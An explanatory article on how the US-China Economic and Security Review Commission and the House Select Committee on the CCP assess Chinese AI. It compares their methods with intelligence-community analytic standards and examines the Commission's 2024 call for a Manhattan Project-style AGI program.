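# Congressional Commission and Committee Assessments of Chinese AI

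## Who assesses Chinese AI for Congress?

Congressional assessments of Chinese artificial intelligence are reports by legislative-branch bodies on how capable Chinese AI is, what danger it poses to the United States and what lawmakers should do about it. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the Commission), a 12-member advisory body, published its *2024 Report to Congress*, which urged lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. In April 2025 the House select committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party (the Select Committee) published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which called the Chinese AI company DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security."

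The CIA and other US intelligence agencies also assess Chinese technology, mostly in secret, and they write under formal rules about evidence and uncertainty. The Commission and the Select Committee are not intelligence agencies and follow different rules, which determine who sits on them, what they can find out and how they agree on a text.

### The Commission

Congress created the Commission on 30 October 2000 in a defense authorization act. Lawmakers were then debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization and permanent normal trade relations. Mike Kuiken, now the Commission's vice chair, said in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress approved both but wanted someone to watch China and the executive branch.

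The United States-China Economic and Security Review Commission gets its powers from 22 U.S.C. 7002, which requires it to report on the national security implications of trade and economic ties between the two countries. Congress requires each annual report to cover eleven subjects, including weapons proliferation, the transfer of advanced technology, the adequacy of US export control laws, Chinese military modernization and Chinese cyber capabilities. Congress last rewrote the list in 2014, and AI is not named in it. The Commission covers AI under those broader subjects, so its members have a good deal of choice in how much attention to give it and from what angle.

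The majority and minority leaders of the Senate, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader each choose three of the 12 members, after consulting senior legislators on the committees that handle the armed services, trade and taxes. Terms last about two years, and leaders can renew them. The members elect a chair and vice chair. Each member has one vote, and since each party's leaders fill six seats, neither side can carry a vote alone when everyone attends. All 12 members voted for the 2024 report.

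The law requires members to have expertise in national security and US-China relations, but not technical knowledge of AI. The Commission's list, *Commission Members*, had ten people in April 2026, mostly former officials and congressional staff. The chair, Randall Schriver, had been an assistant secretary of defense, and Hal Brands is a professor of global affairs. Leland Miller runs a company that surveys the Chinese economy. Most members hold other jobs, which section 7002 does not restrict, and some of those jobs are connected to the industry the Commission writes about. Kuiken, for example, sits on an advisory council of the American AI developer Anthropic.

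A small professional staff, which the Commission's *About Us* page describes as nonpartisan, does much of the research and drafting. In 2024 the staff included nine policy analysts, none with "technology" in their job title. Five covered economics and trade, and four covered security and foreign affairs.

The Commission gets much of its evidence from hearings. It usually holds six a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat, and in 2024 it heard 59 witnesses from government, business, universities and think tanks. One of that year's hearings dealt with current and emerging technologies. The Commission can put witnesses under oath, but section 7002 does not mention subpoenas, so it relies on voluntary witnesses. It also makes fact-finding trips. After a trip to China in 2026, it reported that it had failed to get many of the meetings it wanted, including some with leading Chinese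 technology companies. Kuiken called that "itself a data point", which is fair, but it also means that commissioners had less first-hand contact with the firms they assess than they had hoped for.

The Commission must send Congress a report in unclassified and classified form by 1 December each year. The report must include recommendations for Congress, the President or both, but Congress does not have to follow them.

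### The Select Committee

The Select Committee is newer and has stronger powers. The House created it on 10 January 2023 through *H. Res. 11* (2023), a few days after Republicans took control of the chamber. The resolution allowed up to 16 members, and the House raised the limit to 24 within the same Congress. The Speaker appoints all members and names the chair, but must consult the minority leader on 11 seats. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, has led the committee since 2024.

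Its mandate has changed once. The House originally told it to investigate the "economic, technological, and security progress" of the Chinese Communist Party and the party's competition with the United States. *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (Hudiburg, 2025) explains that the House re-established the committee in January 2025 to make policy recommendations on countering the party's "economic, technological, security, and ideological threats". The committee now starts from the assumption that there is a threat, whereas its original mandate left open how much of a threat a given Chinese advance might be.

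The committee can investigate, hold hearings, publish reports and send proposals to the standing committees, the permanent panels that write legislation, but it cannot act on any bill itself. In most other respects it has the powers of a standing committee, including the power to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or produce documents. The *Rules of the Select Committee* let the chair issue them without a vote. Subpoena power is the largest practical difference between the committee and the Commission. It gives an American company that buys, sells or builds on Chinese AI strong reasons to answer the committee's letters, even when they are only requests, while a developer in China has far fewer.

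The committee adopts reports by majority vote, with a majority of members present, and any member may add dissenting views. The majority party can therefore adopt a report with no votes from the other side, which would be very difficult on the Commission because of its even split. The chair hires and directs the majority's staff, while the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, hires a separate minority staff. Much of the committee's work has nonetheless had support from both parties. Its latest AI report was released jointly by two Republicans, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Committee on Homeland Security (*China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026).

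It is unclear whether the Select Committee will produce more such reports, because the House order that authorizes it covers only the Congress of 2025 and 2026. Speaker Johnson's office (2025) confirmed that the committee would continue for that period, and its reports are due by 31 December 2026. Democrats won the House in the November 2026 elections and will decide in January 2027 whether to renew it. Within days of the vote, Moolenaar asked for renewal in a statement, *The Select Committee on China Should Continue Its Bipartisan Work* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the Democrat likely to chair the Foreign Affairs Committee, is among those who want to move the work to that committee, according to the Taiwanese news report *民主黨重掌美國會 前白宮官員提5大建議籲保留美中委員會* (Newtalk, 2026).

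Rush Doshi, a China official in the Biden White House, and Michael Wessel, one of the Commission's original members, argue for keeping the committee in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee*. They grant the critics' main points, that the committee has no jurisdiction of its own and overlaps with several other bodies. They reply that each standing committee handles only its own part of China policy, and that no other China body in Congress consists entirely of elected members. They would also change what the committee does, starting with its name and rhetoric, and have it look for realistic cooperation with Beijing on problems such as AI. A renewed committee might therefore write rather different reports. The Commission does not need renewal, because its statute has no end date.

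### Secret briefings, but no analytic standard

Both bodies work outside intelligence tradecraft, the methods intelligence analysts use to describe their sources, state their uncertainty and weigh alternative explanations, though they may still use intelligence.

All commissioners must hold security clearances. The Commission may request information directly from the Defense Department, the CIA or any other federal agency, although the agencies can protect especially sensitive sources and methods. In 2024 it received classified briefings from executive agencies and the intelligence community. The House authorized the Select Committee to study intelligence agencies' sources and methods relevant to its subject. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee received classified briefings during their joint investigation, which ended in November 2026. They also drew on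 an advisory from the National Security Agency and two other agencies, and attached a classified annex.

Neither has a rule about how to reason from such material. Intelligence agencies must follow the analytic standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203, but Section 7002, H. Res. 11 and the Select Committee's own rules contain nothing comparable. The Select Committee's rules cover notice periods, quorums, witness lists and travel approvals in some detail, but they let members and staff decide how to grade a source or word a probability.

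The Commission's access to classified information also makes its public reports harder to check. It wrote in 2024 that it places the main insights from its briefings either in the public text or in a classified annex, so a reader may not be able to tell which public statements draw on a briefing. The Indian newspaper The Tribune reported that in 2025 the Commission also put one of its highest-priority recommendations, on the race in AI and other advanced technologies, in a classified annex.

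### The technology in dispute

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition. The Commission described it in 2024 as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second standard is higher, because a system could equal a competent professional in every field and still fall short of the best specialist in each.

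Modern AI models consist largely of weights, billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Many American developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access to the models. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the model. This difference affects the risks of using Chinese AI. A Chinese company's app sends users' data to the company's servers. People who run the company's weights on a private machine need not send it any data, but the model keeps any tendencies or flaws it acquired in training. The developer cannot recall published weights, and outsiders may struggle to trace a copy after a business has adapted and renamed it.

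Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. The weaker model gains some of the stronger one's abilities at a fraction of the original cost. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute with China concerns distillation without permission, which leading American developers forbid in their terms of service. Outsiders find it hard to prove because the best evidence is usually in the account records of the company whose model was targeted.

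Export controls are US rules that require a license to sell certain goods abroad. The controls discussed here cover advanced AI chips, especially those of the American company Nvidia, because training a leading model takes thousands of them. The US government introduced broad limits on chip sales to China in October 2022 and has revised them several times since. American firms also need a license to ship specified goods to foreign organizations on the government's Entity List. Whether a chip reached China legally can therefore depend on the type of chip, the date of sale and the buyer.

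DeepSeek is an AI developer in Hangzhou that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in many written steps before answering. R1 came close to OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model on mathematics and programming tests, and DeepSeek charged far less for its use. The company had said that the final training run for the underlying model cost under $6 million, a figure that excluded research, earlier experiments and the purchase of chips. Within a week DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company.

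R1 alarmed Washington because many officials and investors had believed that American developers were comfortably ahead and that export controls would help keep them there. R1 cast doubt on both beliefs but did not settle whether either was wrong. A strong Chinese model could reflect good engineering, chips bought before the limits tightened, smuggled chips, distillation from American models, or some mixture of these, and each explanation calls for a different policy.

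### The main reports

- 19 November 2024: the Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which contains the AGI program recommendation.
- 16 April 2025: the Select Committee's *DeepSeek Unmasked*, on the company and its models.
- November 2025: the Commission's annual report for 2025, with its *Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2025).
- 18 November 2026: the Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), with a chapter on Chinese AI from chips to models.
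- 20 November 2026: the joint report of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models.

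## How does a congressional report differ from an intelligence estimate?

An intelligence estimate is a written judgement by US intelligence agencies about a foreign matter that nobody can know for certain, such as a government's intentions or a secret program's progress. The analysts who write it must follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets rules for describing sources, wording uncertainty and keeping policy preferences out of the analysis. The Commission and the Select Committee work without such rules. They also have freedoms and powers that analysts lack, which matter a good deal for a commercial technology such as AI.

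### Directive 203

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the intelligence agencies' mistaken judgement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The act created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to coordinate the agencies, and required it to make someone responsible for the objectivity and quality of their analysis. ODNI issued the first version of Directive 203 in June 2007. James Clapper, then the director, signed the current version, *Analytic Standards*, on 2 January 2015.

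ODNI has since made two technical amendments, neither of which changed the standards or the probability scale. One gave more independence to the ombuds, the official who hears complaints of bias. The other requires every agency to train its analysts in the standards each year. The U.S. Intelligence Community's website lists June 2023 as the date of the latest revision.

The directive contains five analytic standards. Analysis must be objective, which means that analysts examine their own assumptions, consider contrary information and do not cling to earlier judgements. It must be independent of political consideration, so analysts may not shape a judgement to support a policy or please an audience. It must be timely enough for readers to act on. It must draw on all available sources, and analysts should point out important gaps and work with collectors to fill them. The fifth standard requires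 analysts to apply nine rules of tradecraft:

1. Describe the sources. Readers should learn how good the evidence is, including whether a source had real access, had a motive to mislead or is out of date.
2. Explain the uncertainty. Analysts give the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the judgement, and say what new signs would change either.
3. Separate information from assumptions and judgements. DeepSeek's statement that a training run cost under $6 million is information, while the belief that the company told the truth is an assumption.
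4. Weigh alternatives. Analysts should test other plausible explanations, especially when the evidence is thin or an unlikely event would do great harm.
5. Be relevant. The text should address what the findings mean for US interests and where there may be openings for action.
6. Argue clearly. The main message comes first, and the text acknowledges significant evidence against it.
7. Explain changes. Analysts tell readers whether a judgement differs from earlier ones, and draw attention to significant disagreements between agencies.
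8. Be accurate. Analysts should not avoid a hard judgement for fear of being wrong, and should word it precisely enough for others to check later.
9. Use charts, maps and other visual material where they help.

Agencies adapt these rules to the purpose, sources and deadline of each product, so a short overnight item can do less than a national estimate. The fourth rule would make the largest difference to most writing about Chinese AI. Before attributing a strong Chinese model to smuggled chips, an analyst would have to consider other explanations, such as distillation, and say how plausible each was.

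### Likelihood and confidence

Analysts who express a probability in words must choose from a fixed scale. It has seven steps, with two equivalent terms for each.

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
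| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

ODNI's likelihood scale stops short of 0 and 100 percent, so none of its terms expresses complete certainty. "Likely" covers a wide range, and an event that analysts call "likely" may have only a 55 percent chance of happening. ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use only one of its two sets of terms, and requires a disclaimer in any product that mixes them.

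A confidence level, unlike a likelihood term, describes how good the basis for a judgement is, including the amount and quality of the evidence, the logic and the analyst's grasp of the subject. An analyst can be highly confident that a tossed coin has a roughly even chance of landing heads. The same analyst might think it likely that a Chinese laboratory used smuggled chips but have low confidence in that judgement because it depends on one trader's story. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence, since readers tend to confuse the two.

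The directive does not define the confidence levels. Published estimates have generally used high, moderate and low. A note in the November 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear program associated high confidence with high-quality information and low confidence with questionable or fragmentary information.

### The ombuds and the reviewers

An analyst who believes that a manager has distorted a judgement for political reasons can complain to the ODNI ombuds. Analysts at other agencies must first use their own agency's procedure, unless they think it will not keep their names confidential. The ombuds can counsel, arbitrate, make recommendations and open an inquiry, but the directive gives it no power to change a text.

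Under the original 2015 text of ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, the head of the office's analytic standards group also served as ombuds. The ombuds is now a senior executive who cannot hold any other ODNI post. This is an improvement, but the ombuds still reports to the deputy director for mission integration. In *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (2026), Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst, and Michael Feinberg, a former FBI official, object that the ombuds therefore answers to the same leadership that would apply any political pressure. They write that acting director Bill Pulte fired the head of the mission integration office in June 2026.

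ODNI also checks quality after publication. It grades hundreds of finished products against the standards, surveys thousands of analysts and managers each year, interviews senior readers, and reports the results to Congress annually. ODNI's archived page *Objectivity* lists another survey, run by the ombuds, of how well the agencies preserve objectivity. The rules of the Commission and the Select Committee don't provide for a similar yearly review of their own reports.

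### How agencies produce a national estimate

The National Intelligence Estimate is the most formal intelligence product and gives the agencies' joint view. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts within ODNI, manages the work. A note in the 2007 Iran estimate describes the usual steps for producing one.

Senior civilian or military officials, or congressional leaders, can request an estimate, or the National Intelligence Council can start one itself. The council's national intelligence officer for the subject then writes terms of reference, a short paper that sets out the main questions, the drafters and the deadline. The intelligence agencies comment on this paper before drafting begins. One or more analysts write a first draft, which the council critiques before sending it to the agencies.

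Representatives of the relevant agencies then meet to coordinate the draft, going through it line by line. They settle the wording and decide how much confidence they have in each key judgement. They also discuss the sources with the people who collected the information, and the CIA's clandestine service checks that no source has been withdrawn or seriously questioned since it reported.

An agency that disagrees with a judgment in an intelligence estimate can have its own view printed under its name. In the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, most agencies judged that Baghdad was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The State Department's intelligence bureau wrote in the same document that the evidence was inadequate, and the bureau turned out to be right.

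The heads of the agencies meet as the National Intelligence Board, chaired by the director, to review and approve the final text. It then goes to the President and other senior readers. The process usually takes at least several months, but it can go much faster under pressure. The agencies finished the 2002 Iraq estimate, which senators had requested before a vote on war, in about three weeks.

The system has worked somewhat differently lately. According to Banco and Landay (2026), in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, the CIA stopped co-writing council assessments in 2025, which reduced the number of joint reports, and has recently resumed work on some of them. A CIA spokesperson disputed this account in an earlier version of the story, published by The Jerusalem Post as *US officials say intelligence sharing fractured during Trump's second term*, saying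 that the agency "participates fully" in the council's process.

The council has also lost staff. The director's office removed the council's acting chair in 2025, after the council found that the Venezuelan government had not directed a gang's entry into the United States. Curlee and Feinberg count at least 21 career staff whom Pulte dismissed from the council in 2026. Curlee says the White House fired her too, so she is not a neutral witness, but ABC News' *Trump's acting director of national intelligence begins firings at agency, sources say* (2026) also reported dismissals at ODNI that June. Jay Clayton, now the director, has asked some former ODNI employees to return, according to an NBC News report quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). None of these accounts mentions work on Chinese AI, but they suggest that fewer specialists from fewer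 agencies have been checking each other's drafts.

### What the agencies have published on Chinese AI

A national estimate on Chinese AI would normally be secret. The closest public equivalent is the Annual Threat Assessment, which Congress requires by law and the National Intelligence Council prepares with the intelligence agencies. It covers far more subjects than an estimate, but in less detail, and includes only a few sentences on Chinese AI.

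ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) came out in March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released R1. It states that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. On the directive's scale, "almost certainly" means a probability of 95 to 99 percent. That probability applies to the existence of the strategy, and the sentence gives no estimate of how likely China is to succeed. The judgement was fairly safe, because the Chinese government had published a plan in 2017 to become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030.

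The analysts were less certain of their next judgement, that the Chinese military "probably plans to use large language models" for deception, fake news, impersonation and attack networks. "Probably" means 55 to 80 percent, so they allowed at least a one-in-five chance that the military had no such plans. Other sentences had no likelihood term. For example, the assessment described Chinese firms as world leaders in voice and image recognition without making clear whether this was an established fact or the analysts' judgement.

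"Almost certainly" and "probably" also come from different sets of terms. The directive requires a disclaimer when a document mixes the sets, but neither the introduction nor the foreword contains one. The lapse is small, but it shows that the agencies do not always follow their own rules closely.

Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, released the next assessment on 18 March 2026 (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) describes China as "the most capable competitor" in AI and states that it "aims to displace" the United States as global leader by 2030. It drops the words "almost certainly", so the earlier judgement now reads as a statement of fact. The AI section does not explain the change, although the directive requires analysts to tell readers how their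 major judgements compare with earlier ones. The difference between 99 percent and certainty is slight, and the change may simply be the result of editing, but readers cannot tell whether it is.

Another passage in the 2026 text uses the scale rather oddly. It says that China "will likely" keep trying to maintain American dependence on goods such as critical minerals, while speeding up efforts to reduce its own dependence on the United States in semiconductors and AI. On the scale, "likely" means a probability of only 55 to 80 percent, yet Beijing has openly pursued self-reliance for years. A common vocabulary helps only if analysts use it consistently, and here they seem to have used the weaker term for the better-established claim.

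The public assessments also include little of their evidence. The AI passages have no footnotes, source descriptions or confidence levels. In its technology section, ODNI cited only "some forecasts" for the size of China's technology sector in 2026, and it gave no source for the figure that as much as 80 percent of US economic espionage cases, as of 2021, involved Chinese entities. Secrecy can hardly explain every omission, because the same assessment cites health officials' data for its figures on drug deaths. The classified versions may well describe their sources properly, but people who see only the public text can't check.

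### Point by point

| Question | National estimate | Congressional report |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question? | Senior officials, congressional leaders or the National Intelligence Council | Congress sets the Commission's subjects and its members choose the emphasis. The Select Committee picks topics within its House mandate. |
| What sources do the writers use? | Secret and public information, with descriptions of its quality | Testimony, company records, commissioned research and published work, plus some classified briefings |
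| How do they state uncertainty? | Seven likelihood terms and separate confidence levels | In words of their own choosing |
| How do they show disagreement? | Agencies record dissents on particular judgements | Members vote on the text and may add separate views |
| Who reviews the draft? | The council, the other agencies and the agency heads | The body's own staff and members |
| May they advise on policy? | No | Yes. The Commission must, and the Select Committee's mandate includes it. |

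The sharpest difference, shown in the last row, is whether the report recommends policy. The U.S. Intelligence Community states on its website that it "does not make policy recommendations," while the law requires the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission to include recommendations in every annual report. An intelligence analyst may estimate how many advanced chips China could produce if Washington tightened export controls, but may not argue for tightening them. Commissioners may do both in the same chapter.

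This freedom can bias a report. Writers who know which recommendation they want have a reason to choose evidence that supports it and leave out doubts that would weaken the case. This can happen even when the writers are honest. Intelligence agencies try to prevent it by keeping assessment separate from recommendation, so that an official who opposes a policy can still use the assessment behind it.

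The separation is less complete in practice than on paper. The foreword to the 2026 threat assessment credits President Trump with "sealing the U.S.–Mexico border", which reads like praise for a policy. The AI section calls it "essential" that humans keep control of AI, which reads like advice. Three current and former officials told Reuters, as The Jerusalem Post reported, that some analysts now avoid judgements that conflict with the White House's views, though the officials did not say on which topics. Readers cannot detect a judgement that an analyst decided not to write, whereas they can see a commissioner's policy preference in the report.

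Disagreement is also easier to follow in an estimate, because each dissenting agency is named alongside the claim it disputes. Readers learn much less from a unanimous vote on a long congressional report. Members may support the report as a whole while doubting individual sentences, or may have agreed on vague wording so that everyone would support it.

Public versions of intelligence assessments, however, often omit such detail. In 2025, ODNI reported that the CIA considered a research-related origin of COVID-19 more likely than a natural one. The passage didn't include the other agencies' positions or a confidence level, although the CIA had publicly described its confidence as low two months earlier. The CIA's October 2002 public paper on Iraq's weapons also left out the dissents in the classified estimate. The fairest comparison would be between a congressional report and a full classified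 estimate, which the public almost never sees.

### What congressional bodies can do that agencies mostly cannot

The Commission and the Select Committee can question witnesses in public. A chip engineer, an AI executive and a critic of export controls can testify at the same hearing, and anyone can read their testimony and judge whether the report used it fairly. Intelligence analysts also consult outside experts, but usually in private. Since 2005 the Commission has also been subject to the federal law on advisory committees, which generally requires open meetings and public records, with exceptions for secret material.

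The Select Committee can also subpoena records from American companies. US intelligence agencies focus on foreign targets, and laws and executive orders restrict what they may collect about Americans. Yet much of the best evidence about Chinese AI is in the United States. Nvidia has records of who bought its chips, and American developers hold account records that could expose distillation. The committee may therefore learn things that an agency would struggle to obtain from China.

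Congressional bodies can also judge American policy. This matters because Chinese progress depends partly on decisions in Washington, such as which chips to restrict and how much to spend on enforcement. An assessment of only China's intentions and abilities would leave out much of what lawmakers can change. The Commission, for example, is required to address whether US export control laws are adequate, which intelligence analysts have to leave to others.

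Finally, these bodies can publish their evidence. When a report has footnotes and named witnesses, a company can reply, a researcher can rerun a test and a reporter can call a source, so outsiders can find mistakes within days. By contrast, the agencies declassified the key judgements of the 2002 Iraq estimate in July 2003, four months after the invasion. But publication helps only when the evidence for a claim is public, and both congressional bodies put some of theirs in classified annexes. Neither body can intercept a Chinese laboratory's messages or recruit someone who works there, so they know less than the agencies about the private plans of Chinese companies and officials. For those, they depend largely on public statements, leaks and whatever the agencies tell them.

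## Why did the Commission call for an AGI crash program in 2024?

Commissioners gave most of their reasons in interviews, where they argued that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage and that the United States should act without waiting for proof that China was trying to build it. The 2024 report contains little of this reasoning. Its section on AI, about 26 pages long, covers Chinese chips, data centers, models and military contracts but never mentions AGI.

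### What the Commission asked for

In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made 32 recommendations, picked ten as the most important and put the AGI program first. It asked Congress to "establish and fund" a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. It then named two specific steps.

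One of the Commission's recommendations was to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others". Congress normally funds agencies a year at a time, so they cannot easily promise a company steady business. A multiyear contract commits the agency for longer, and the company can rely on that commitment to borrow and build.

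The other step was to have the defense secretary give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The rating comes from the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the rules that let the government move its orders up a supplier's queue. Most military contracts carry a lower rating, DO. A supplier that cannot deliver everything on time must fill DO orders before ordinary commercial ones, and DX orders before both. Suppliers generally have to accept rated orders, and they must pass the rating on to their own suppliers of parts. The Pentagon reserves DX for a few programs of the highest national priority. In 2007, it gave the rating to the mine-resistant trucks it was rushing to troops in Iraq.

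A DX rating could therefore put a government AI project ahead of every private buyer of American-made transformers or cooling equipment. It would help less with advanced AI chips, the scarcest item. American companies design most of these chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, mainly in Taiwan, where US priority rules do not apply. The US government could require Nvidia to fill its orders first, but it could not order a factory in Taiwan to produce more.

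The Commission set no budget or deadline for the program, chose no agency to run it and did not say who would own the result. It also set no conditions on safety or on how such a system would be controlled. Mike Kuiken told Axios in February 2025 that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies and that "we sort of left that to the executive branch". The Commission was more cautious elsewhere in the report, where it asked for a task force to assess whether export controls were working and a roadmap of the quantum technology supply chain. It did not ask for a study of how close either country was to AGI.

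The Commission's definition of AGI sets two standards, matching humans and surpassing the best of them, so a company under contract could claim to have finished at the lower standard while the government insisted on the higher one. The wording may also have changed around the time of release, since MeriTalk and The Washington Times (2024) both quoted the definition with "usurp" where the posted report has "surpass".

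### What the technology chapter found

The evidence most closely related to the recommendation is in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the third chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 report. In it, the Commission found that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, and that China was having "mixed success" across the main parts of the AI competition.

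The Commission cited an estimate that Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind the world's leaders in mass-producing the most advanced chips. A Huawei executive had said that the company's 910B chip reached up to 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, in training large language models. The Commission compared this claim with an independent analysis by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which found a smaller improvement than Huawei had advertised. It concluded that China was unlikely to catch up at scale in high-end AI chips on its own with current technology.

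The gap in computing power was also wide. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 67 percent of the world cloud market, while the three largest Chinese providers held about 8 percent. China planned to raise its national computing capacity by half between 2023 and 2025. But Chinese firms could get around the chip controls by renting restricted Nvidia chips from data centers abroad, because no chip crosses a border when a customer uses it remotely. The Commission noted that the U.S. government had no comprehensive power to stop this.

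The evidence on models was less consistent. Engineers and industry insiders interviewed by The New York Times in February 2024 put Chinese companies at least a year behind, and in April Alibaba's chairman put the gap at two years. By June some analysts thought models from Baidu and Zhipu AI matched OpenAI's GPT-4 on certain measures. The Commission described Chinese government censorship as a handicap. Developers had to test a model with at least 20,000 questions before release, and to list thousands more that it would refuse to answer.

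For military AI, the Commission relied on CSET's study of Chinese army contracts from April to November 2020. Of nearly 2,000 contracts, 119 appeared to concern AI directly. Autonomous vehicles accounted for 38 percent of those, and command and control for only 4 percent. The Commission warned that the sample was dated and came from before ChatGPT's release. The intelligence agencies' analytic standards require this kind of caution.

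None of this is evidence of a Chinese AGI program. The Commission described a government that wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, make its own chips, spread AI through industry and use it in war. A country could pursue all of those aims without trying to build a system that outperforms people at everything. The Commission also did not argue that AGI was feasible soon. It came closest to stating a premise in the chapter's summary, where it predicted that countries leading in technologies with "first mover advantages" will tip the balance of power, but it did not apply that idea to AGI anywhere in the chapter.

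The recommendation also had little to do with the problems the chapter documented best. Chinese companies were renting computing power, and Chinese developers relied heavily on American open-weight models, which let them build on US work without paying for the original training. None of the chapter's six recommendations would have dealt with either problem. A crash program might have widened the American lead, but Chinese companies could still have rented chips and downloaded the models.

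### Where the idea came from

The Commission's later section on AI cited no witness in support of a crash program, although the Commission had held a hearing on emerging technologies on 1 February 2024, which is the obvious place to look for the proposal's origin. Nine witnesses appeared at the hearing on three panels, which covered the risks of Chinese technology products in the United States, Chinese military use of AI and quantum technology, and commercial applications. They came from think tanks, a law firm, a security company, a defense software firm and a federal biotechnology commission, and none came from a developer of leading AI models.

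The hearing helps explain why a report that found the United States ahead still called for a race. Jacob Helberg, who co-chaired it, argued in his opening statement that "parity means the West is losing". China has about four times the US population, so if its workers became as productive as Americans, its economy could be four times as large, and perhaps its military too. Helberg therefore argued, in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), that American technology policy should aim for dominance. On this view, a lead of a year or two is not reassuring, because any narrowing of it is a loss.

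Kuiken proposed the program, telling Axios that he had "put this idea on the table" with his fellow commissioners. The transcript of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's February hearing does not list him as a member, so he seems to have joined later in the year. Before that he was national security adviser to Senator Chuck Schumer, and he worked on the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which gave federal money to chip manufacturers. His proposal to pay private companies to reach a national goal fit that experience.

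The recommendation also fit the Commission's view of its job. In Texas National Security Review's recorded panel discussion *25 Years of the US-China Commission* (2026), the chair, Randall Schriver, said that members look for issues on or beyond the horizon so that Congress can learn about them early. A body that does this will sometimes make recommendations before the evidence supports them, which is easier to defend when it recommends hearings or studies than when it recommends a national crash program.

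Kuiken said on the same panel that the members have "a robust debate" about many recommendations before they agree. The 2024 vote was unanimous and nobody wrote a dissent, so the public cannot tell whether any commissioner had doubts about the AGI program. Commissioner Leland Miller told ChinaTalk that the staff commonly object when a member wants to make a claim that the evidence does not support. But the AGI recommendation made no factual claim about China, so the staff had little to object to.

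Some commissioners had ties to companies that might benefit from more government spending on AI. Helberg was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the US military. Kuiken sits on Anthropic's advisory council and advises the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on technology competition with China. The Hoover Institution lists both of Kuiken's roles without start dates, so they may have begun after the 2024 report. A week before the report's release, OpenAI had published its own proposals for US AI strategy, which also called for more government funding. None of this shows that a company shaped the recommendation, but the program would have paid "leading" AI companies and the report did not explain why they needed the money, so readers had reason to want a written justification.

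Helberg explained the call on the day of release. In the Reuters story *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Tong quoted him as saying that "China is racing towards AGI". He added that countries that exploit rapid technological change first can often shift the balance of power. He suggested faster permits for data centers as an example of how government and business could work together, though this is a much more modest step than a new Manhattan Project.

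### Lovely's critique

The journalist Garrison Lovely challenged Helberg's statement the same day. He searched the report for AGI and found only a handful of mentions, all in the recommendations. He asked why the Commission had left out solid evidence of a Chinese race if it had any. He objected that Reuters had printed a commissioner's serious allegation unchallenged, and that far more people would read the news story than an 800-page report with nothing in it to support the claim. He did not claim that China was *not* racing. He compared the episode to the "missile gap", the false belief of the late 1950s that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States.

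The AI section supports his most important point. Helberg made his claim in public and did not mention any secret source, though the proof may have been secret.

Lovely also examined the Chinese government's 2017 plan for AI, which aimed for an industry worth 1 trillion yuan and world leadership by 2030. He read these as ordinary goals for industrial growth, far short of the upheaval that AGI would bring. The plan is weak evidence for either side, though. It was published five years before ChatGPT, and the government might well have kept quiet about any later decision to pursue AGI.

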